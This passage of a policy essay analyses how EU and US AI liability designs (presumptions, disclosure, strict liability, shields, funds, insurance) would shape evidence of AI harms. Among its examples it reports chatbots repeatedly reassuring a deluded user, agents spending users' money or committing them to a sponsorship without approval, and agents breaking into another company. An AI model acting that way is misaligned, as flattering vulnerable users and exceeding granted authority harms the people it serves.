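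That power will probably vary by country. According to Freeman and colleagues, Denmark's draft law expressly allows such orders, whereas Finland's covers only how a company presents existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing. Legal advice may also be less confidential than in the United States. The law firm Reed Smith warns in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. Companies could therefore take sensitive questions to outside lawyers.

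Courts cannot order a company to disclose a study it never did. They may keep the material a company discloses confidential, so a judge could see strong evidence of harm that doctors and researchers never hear about. Member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the European Commission will collect these in a public database, but the database will not include settlements.

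Companies can also ask for evidence from claimants. In a chatbot case this might include medical records and conversations that the claimant left out.

### The presumptions

The directive makes some facts easier to prove through presumptions, all of which the company can rebut. The chatbot examples below are hypothetical.

| The court presumes | When | Possible chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose evidence that it had to hand over | It withholds its tests for flattery |
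| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | It does not keep a safety log that the law requires |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | It suddenly answers an ordinary question with threats |
| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Earlier cases have linked the same defect to delusions |
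| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely | The claimant would have to explain how the model works internally |

The American vaccine table lists injuries and deadlines in advance, whereas European judges will have to decide in each case whether these conditions apply. To decide what damage is typical of a defect, they are supposed to rely mainly on similar cases. Few such cases will exist at first, and each successful claim could make the next one easier. If the early judgments are wrong, later courts could repeat the error unless they also look at evidence from people who never sued.

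The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove probably matters most for AI. Suppose a defective chatbot doubles the risk of psychosis, so that 106 of its heavy users fall ill in a year instead of 53. For each of the 106, there is then an even chance that the chatbot caused the illness. A court that required a high degree of probability would reject all 106 claims, including the 53 for illnesses the chatbot caused. If the court accepted an even chance as "likely", it would recognise all 106, twice the number the chatbot caused. The directive does not put a figure on "likely".

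### The time limits

An injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue also expires ten years after the product went on the market. This limit extends to 25 years if the injury appeared too slowly for her to sue in time, as with many cancers.

The extension applies when an illness takes years to appear, but not when only its cause takes years to identify. Someone who fell ill in 2028 because of a chatbot launched in 2027 would normally lose her claim in 2037, even if doctors did not discover the connection until 2038. A delay this long is plausible, since many subpostmasters waited more than ten years for anyone to believe them.

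Frequent updates complicate this limit. A substantial modification counts as a new product and starts another ten years, but a minor update does not. A substantial change after 9 December should also bring a chatbot that was on the market before that date under the new rules. Companies and claimants will probably dispute which changes are substantial.

### Chatbot text as product or information

The preamble also states that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of files such as e-books. This could defeat many claims against chatbot companies, because chatbots harm people mainly through what they read. An Austrian newspaper once advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice hurt her foot. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product.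 A chatbot company could argue that the same advice from a chatbot is also just information.

The claimant's best reply is that she is complaining about the software's design rather than a sentence it produced. She might object, for example, that the chatbot agreed with her for months and never suggested that she see a doctor. Unlike an e-book, which contains the same words for every reader, a chatbot composes its replies while it runs, using information stored about the user. According to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution".

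The design argument is stronger for repeated behaviour than for a single wrong answer. The man in Seattle who apparently took sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT would have a case much like the newspaper reader's. A user whose delusions a chatbot encouraged every night seems to have a better case, but the directive does not settle the question. If courts treat all chatbot text as information, that user will lose even if his diagnosis is clear.

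### A delusional user's claim

Suppose a German man starts using a free chatbot in March 2027, two months after its launch. By August he believes the chatbot has chosen him to reveal a new kind of physics. He loses his job and spends three weeks in hospital, where a psychiatrist diagnoses delusional disorder. In his chat log, he asks eleven times whether he is imagining things, and each time the chatbot reassures him that he is not. He claims €12,000 for lost wages and treatment.

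| Question | 1985 rules | New rules | What decides it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Disputed | Yes, but the company can argue that its text is information | The judge's view of the law |
| Does the injury count? | Depends on how national law treats psychological harm | Yes, if it is medically recognised | The diagnosis |
| Can he see the company's tests? | Only if national procedure allows it | Yes, once his claim is plausible | The log |
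| Was the chatbot defective? | He has to prove it | A likely defect may be enough | The log, the tests or a presumption |
| Did the defect cause his illness? | He has to prove it | A likely link may be enough | A presumption, which his medical history may rebut |

Under the old rules, he would probably have failed on the last question, even if he had persuaded a court that the chatbot was a product. His log shows what the chatbot wrote to him, but not how often it wrote such things to people who stayed well. Under the new rules, the log should make his claim plausible enough for a court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the tests show that the company's staff had found this behaviour dangerous, he may be able to prove the defect without relying on a presumption. He would probably still need a presumption to establish causation.

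The chat log could also help the company. If the user's first message described the same delusion, it would be harder to blame the chatbot for starting the illness, though the chatbot might have made it worse. Germany also lets a manufacturer avoid liability if it proves that the state of science did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That would be difficult to prove in 2027, because researchers published tests of how chatbots respond to delusions in 2025. Finland's draft law does not allow this defence, according to Freeman and colleagues.

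Suppose he had the same delusions, but his sister looked after him until he recovered and he never saw a doctor. He would have no certified injury, so his claim would fail before anyone read the log. The court records would not include his illness, even though the chatbot had behaved in the same way.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue under national rules that require proof of fault. Such claims can cover some losses that the product rules leave out, and people can bring them against a company that uses an AI system as well as the one that made it. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

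According to *Manipulation and the AI Act*, the proposal contained a presumption of causality that applied if the claimant showed that the defendant had broken a relevant law, that its negligence had probably influenced the AI system's output, and that this output had caused the damage. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) adds that providers of high-risk AI systems would have had to disclose documents and logs to claimants.

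The proposal might have helped the woman rejected by the biased hiring program, because the EU's main law on AI safety, the AI Act, classes hiring as a high-risk use. The proposal would have done much less for the man with delusions. General-purpose chatbots are not usually classed as high-risk, and he would still have had to prove that the chatbot's replies made him ill, the hardest part of his case.

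Some politicians want the proposal back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable, though the new product rules already treat software much like a charger. Her concern about harm during testing and development, when a product may not yet be on the market, is a better argument for another law. Only people, not companies, can claim under the product rules, so she could also have cited the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents last summer.

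Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The Act can require companies to prevent harm, but it does not give injured people a right to compensation.

### How far the member states have got

In August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws. Twelve states had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

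Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Sweden will probably be a few weeks late, since a parliamentary committee backed a law that would apply from 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not submitted a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

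In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. She has to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

The delays could help researchers tell whether a rise in claims comes from the new law or from a real change in illness. If the same chatbot is available in Germany and Spain but only Germany has the new rules, a rise in claims in Germany alone would suggest that the law was responsible, while a rise in hospital admissions for psychosis in both countries would suggest a real change in illness. The comparison would work only if the delay lasted long enough for cases to reach court, and even then German news coverage might prompt people in Spain to claim.

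### Predictions about the effects

Nobody has evidence yet of how the new rules work, because they cover only products sold from 9 December. Freeman and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Covington, expect more claims because of the new presumptions, the disclosure duties and the inclusion of software and psychological harm. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) rates the risk for companies in Hungary and Croatia as medium to high, though it says the Croatian changes make complex cases easier "at least in theory". Both firms sell advice on the new rules, so they have a reason to emphasise the risk.

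The dispute between consumer protection and industry interests is also mostly about what stricter liability will do. Supporters expect it to make AI companies more careful, while opponents expect more regulation to hold back European business. In the preamble to the new rules, the European Parliament and Council of the EU predicted that clearer rules would encourage people and companies to adopt AI. They also asked consumer protection authorities to tell affected people how to claim, which could increase the number of claims.

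The Commission has to evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Its report must cover costs and benefits, a comparison with other developed countries and the availability of insurance. The directive does not require the Commission to count how many people AI products have injured, or how many of those people claimed compensation.

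## What each design of AI liability would do to the evidence

The United States has no equivalent of the EU directive. In 2025 and 2026, its legislators proposed some laws that would make AI companies easier to sue and others that would protect them. Congress has passed none of the federal bills so far. Supporters and opponents argue mostly about fairness, safety and innovation, but each design would also change which injuries are recorded.

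### Negligence

Americans injured by an AI system can already sue for negligence. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that such general rules are enough, because legislators cannot foresee how a technology will develop and the largest companies end up shaping the laws meant to restrain them.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is less confident. Courts have no agreed standard for judging whether a company developed its AI carefully, and several companies may have contributed to one product. The user's own carelessness can also reduce or eliminate compensation. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, wastes $10,000 of a man's money, and a court finds him 30% to blame because he gave it his bank password. He would recover $7,000 in most states. In Alabama, Maryland,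 North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia he could get nothing, so lawyers there would probably turn him away, leaving no court record of his loss.

Several bills would strengthen claims of this kind. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create another duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face both lawsuits and criminal charges over hacking (Graham,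 *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Supporters in the Senate argue that this would give companies more reason to stop rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

What the company knew is central to a negligence case. That helped the subpostmasters get Fujitsu's error logs, but it also gave Meta's lawyers a reason to edit research. Negligence rules will therefore tend to bring out existing documents while discouraging companies from creating new ones. Criminal charges could discourage openness further, because employees who fear prosecution have good reason not to talk.

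### Strict liability

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin, would let people sue for negligence or under strict liability. In some cases a court could infer a defect that no one had identified, if the harm was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not come solely from something else.

The bill's definition of harm is much wider than the EU's. It covers financial loss, emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Claimants would not need a diagnosis, so a woman whom a chatbot had persuaded to leave her family could bring a claim even if no psychiatrist found her ill. More people would come forward, but courts would have less evidence to check their accounts against.

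The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would require victims to prove less but would cover far fewer harms. Developers of the most powerful models would be liable without proof of a defect, but only for catastrophes. These include at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The deaths can occur in one event or accumulate over twelve months across one developer's models. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove carelessness or a defect when the evidence is inside the companies' labs. Opponents of wide liability fear a flood of lawsuits, and for that reason a federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum urges Congress to avoid open-ended rules.

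A threshold of 100 deaths would give both sides a reason to dispute the count. At $5 million per death, a developer would owe nothing under this bill for 99 deaths and $500 million for 100, although families could still sue under other laws. Lawyers for one family would have a strong reason to look for 99 more deaths, and might uncover some that nobody had connected with AI. They might also count deaths that AI didn't cause. Roughly 9,500 of ChatGPT's American users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, so wrongly attributing just over 1% of those deaths to ChatGPT would reach the threshold.

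Neither bill would remove the reward for ignorance, because claimants would normally still have to prove causation.

### Liability shields

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses almost the same thresholds for the opposite purpose. Developers of frontier models would not be liable for critical harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026; Fortune, 2026). They would also have to publish safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). Anthropic opposes the bill, and its spokesman called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

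The public might learn something new from the published reports. But recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known risk, so a company that tested for a danger and found it would be easier to sue than one that never tested. SB 3444 would probably suppress research more than ordinary negligence does, unless the law also specified which tests to run.

The best argument for a liability shield is that companies will accept outside scrutiny in return. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, licensed by government, certify developers that volunteer for inspection. Certified companies would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball thinks competing private bodies would adapt faster than a regulator. A California bill, SB 813, took a similar approach, and Haykel objects that certifiers who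 depend on developers' fees may compete by being lenient. Mississippi's silica screening company had the same kind of incentive. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general close a lax certifier, but the attorney general's staff would have needed the ability to recognise one.

The proposed federal RISE Act would protect developers who publish detailed documentation from claims over errors their AI systems make when used by doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. The professional would be responsible instead. If a doctor relied on an AI system that missed a tumour, the patient could still sue, but the case would probably be recorded as medical malpractice, so the number of recorded AI injuries would fall even if patients were no safer.

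### No-fault funds and flat payments

Haykel also considers a no-fault fund, which would pay set amounts for listed harms such as unauthorised purchases. Claimants would be paid sooner and developers could predict their costs. But nobody has the data to set the contributions, the safest companies might stay out if joining were voluntary, and members might spend less on safety if a common fund paid for the harm. Haykel suggests starting with a pilot in an area like financial services. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, adds that governments can justify public money for vaccine injuries because vaccination benefits everyone, but that this is harder to argue for harm from a company's chatbot.

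According to Haykel, such a fund would only have to verify that a harm occurred and was on the list. This works for a purchase, but a delusion would be on the list only if AI caused it, so the fund would also have to establish causation. Suppose it instead presumed causation whenever a first psychosis began during heavy chatbot use. About 180 of the 677,000 heaviest American users in the earlier example would qualify each year even if chatbots were harmless. At the vaccine programme's average award of about $378,000, the fund would pay them $68 million a year and record their psychoses as harms caused by AI.

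None of the American bills described here would give victims a flat payment. The closest AI proposal is Haykel's schedule of set amounts, and existing examples are the Dutch €30,000 and the £75,000 for subpostmasters. Fixed sums allow claims from people who could never have proved their losses. They also leave poorer records, because someone who takes £75,000 need not establish whether she lost £5,000 or £70,000. A flat payment for chatbot delusions would be unusually easy to claim fraudulently. If the main proof were a log in which a chatbot endorsed a strange belief, anyone could produce one within a few hours.

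### Private insurance

Insurers could become the main record-keepers for AI harm, as they are for car crashes, but only for harm they cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from businesses' general liability cover. But according to Tran, large insurers are piloting policies that cover losses from chatbots' false statements.

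Supporters of insurance expect insurers to inspect their customers and charge the careless ones more. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds cases where this happened and others where insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants the law to require insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a specialised insurer that the major developers jointly own.

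An insurance exclusion can keep an injury out of the records without changing anyone's legal rights. If a small clinic's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice and the clinic's policy excludes AI, a lawyer may decline the case because the clinic cannot pay damages itself. A more inventive lawyer would blame the receptionist for failing to check the chatbot's answers, hoping the insurer would cover that mistake.

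### Predicted effects

Each prediction in the table draws on a case from another kind of injury, so none warrants more than moderate confidence. "Moderate" means extensive records or a comparison support the effect in that case. "Weak" means there are other good explanations for what happened in the case, or the case is only a loose analogy.

| Design | Detection | Relabelling | Prolongation | Feigning | Suppression |
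|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Slow, then large: Horizon civil case (moderate) | Some: railway spine (weak) | Some: Saskatchewan before 1995 (weak) | Some: railway spine (weak) | High: Meta's research (moderate) |
| Strict liability | Medium: German accident law of 1884 (weak) | High if one side picks the experts: silica screening (moderate) | Some: Australian injury claims (weak) | Some: German accident pensions (weak) | Medium: DuPont's knowledge of C8 (weak) |
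| No-fault fund with a list | High for listed injuries: vaccine shoulder claims (moderate) | High near the edge of the list: vaccine shoulder claims (moderate) | Some, if payments can stop: German accident pensions (weak) | Low if medical records are required: vaccine programme (weak) | High for unlisted injuries: German ruling of 1926 (weak) |
| Flat payment | High: Horizon Shortfall Scheme (moderate) | High if little proof is needed: Dutch childcare benefits (weak) | Low: English whiplash tariff (weak) | Some: Dutch childcare benefits (weak) | Low, but hides the size of losses: Horizon Shortfall Scheme (moderate) |
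| Liability shield | Low: English coal miners (weak) | High, towards unprotected defendants: English whiplash tariff (weak) | Low: Lithuanian drivers (weak) | Low: Saskatchewan after 1995 (weak) | High: Horizon prosecutions (moderate) |
| Insurance with AI exclusions | High for covered harms: German decision of 1889 (weak) | High, towards covered causes: English whiplash tariff (weak) | Some: American car insurance with low thresholds (weak) | Some: Quebec back injuries (weak) | High for excluded harms: Lithuanian drivers (weak) |

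The predictions about prolongation and feigning are the least certain, because researchers have rarely managed to measure either effect. Claims might prolong symptoms more in chatbot cases than in most others, because a claimant recovering from a delusion may have to spend years rereading and defending the conversations that encouraged it.

### Harms that are easy to verify

A bank statement proves a loss under any of these designs, and the agent's log will often show what caused it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, and he eventually spent almost €4,000 to attend. If the log shows that he never approved the sponsorship, a fund could pay him quickly with little risk of fraud. The fund could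 also use such logs to identify claimants who had approved a purchase and later regretted it.

A death is as easy to verify as a drained bank account, but its cause may be harder to establish. If an AI system tells a hospital pump to deliver ten times the right dose and the patient dies, the records can show what caused the death. Records usually cannot show whether months of conversation with an AI system caused a suicide. A law that treats all deaths alike would produce good evidence about deaths like the overdose and poor evidence about deaths like the suicide.

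### Delusion, dependence and lost skill

Psychiatrists can diagnose a delusion, so courts and funds can at least establish that the person was ill. Dependence on a chatbot has no established diagnosis. A person might still claim for it under the broad definition in the AI LEAD Act, and the number of claims would then depend more on lawyers' advertising than on how many people cannot stop using chatbots.

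Lost skill is even harder to recognise, because the person who has lost it may not notice. A radiologist who has read scans with AI for three years might find fewer tumours alone than she used to, but nobody would know without comparing her results on the same test before and after. Even if the test showed a decline, she would have no loss that a court would compensate until she made a mistake, and the person injured by that mistake would be her patient. Liability of any design will probably miss this harm. Hospitals could detect it by testing doctors without AI once a year.

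### Harms without a claimant

Some injured people never learn they were injured. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a hiring program shortlists 300 men but only 240 women. About 60 women have lost a place on the shortlist, but each of the 760 rejected women has only an 8% chance of being one of them, and none can see the other applicants' results. Discrimination law sometimes lets a group sue over figures like these, but someone has to obtain the figures first. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a regulator rather than a claimant established that the use of nationality was discriminatory.

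Small losses spread across many people also go unclaimed. OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, according to Haykel. If an agent did this to a million people, they would lose about $31 million in total, and hardly any would hire a lawyer. The AI LEAD Act would let a group of consumers or an attorney general sue on behalf of everyone affected. A court could recognise the harm without a million claims, but only if a bank, regulator or journalist had noticed the pattern.

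### Measures that would improve evidence under any design

**Preserved logs.** Yao would make detailed record-keeping part of an AI developer's duty of care. Courts could enforce this through an adverse inference, which lets a judge or jury assume that missing records would have hurt the side that should have kept them. The rule should also apply to claimants who delete conversations. The objection is that keeping these records threatens users' privacy. By OpenAI's estimate, more than a million people a week had conversations with signs of suicidal planning. Even a rule that preserved only those conversations would create a huge collection of highly sensitive records that hackers and divorce lawyers would want. Letting users delete their own chats would reduce the danger, though doing so would weaken any later claim they made.

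**Incident reports.** California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents. The SAFE AI Act would create a federal duty to report incidents (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Haykel points out that such reports would also supply the data a compensation fund needs. But a reporting duty gives companies a reason to look less hard for incidents, especially if claimants can use the reports in court. American aviation law offers a compromise by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about crashes out of damages suits, while leaving the facts its investigators gather available. A similar rule for AI would deny victims a convenient piece of evidence but make reports franker. Incident reports also can't be used to calculate a rate of harm unless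 companies disclose how many people used the product.

**Access for researchers.** The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms. Extending this to chatbots would let outsiders compare users who became ill with users who stayed well. But chat logs are hard to make anonymous, because people name their employers and describe their families. Researchers could work inside a secure facility and take out only totals. This is slow and expensive, though, and still exposes private conversations to strangers. Companies will also worry about their trade secrets.

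**Neutral panels.** A jointly chosen panel like the one that studied C8 could decide whether a type of chatbot behaviour causes illness before thousands of claimants have a stake in the answer. The main objection is time, since the C8 scientists needed about seven years and GPT-4o was available for 21 months. A panel on AI should therefore study a behaviour that persists across models, such as agreeing with delusions. Its findings should be open to revision, unlike those on C8, because an early mistake could otherwise bar valid claims permanently.

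**Health registries.** A chatbot study like the Danish one on autism and vaccines would need to link people's medical records to records of their chatbot use, and many people would reasonably refuse to allow that. Those who volunteered might differ from everyone else. The United States also has no national health register. Even where registries exist, they would miss dependence and lost skill, which doctors rarely record.

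**Paying for treatment before deciding blame.** The American fund for oil spills, which Haykel cites as a possible model for AI, pays victims when the polluter will not, then tries to recover the money. A similar fund could pay for an assessment and therapy as soon as someone fell ill. A doctor would then record the symptoms before any lawyer became involved, and the patient would not have to stay ill to get help. Giving 10,000 Americans a year $2,000 of care each would cost $20 million, or about 30 cents for each of ChatGPT's 67.7 million American weekly users in 2025. Some of the money would go to people whose illness had nothing to do with AI, and easy funding can lead to unnecessary treatment. The fund should therefore record the treatment separately from any finding about what caused the illness.

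Any list of AI injuries will contain mistakes, so a law could set **fixed review dates**, requiring independent scientists to review the list every two years and publish their reasons. New evidence may not be available in time for each review, and politicians could still choose sympathetic reviewers. A known date can also set off a rush of claims, as the planned removal of shoulder injuries from the vaccine table apparently did. Applying each removal only to injuries that begin after the review would take away the reason to rush.
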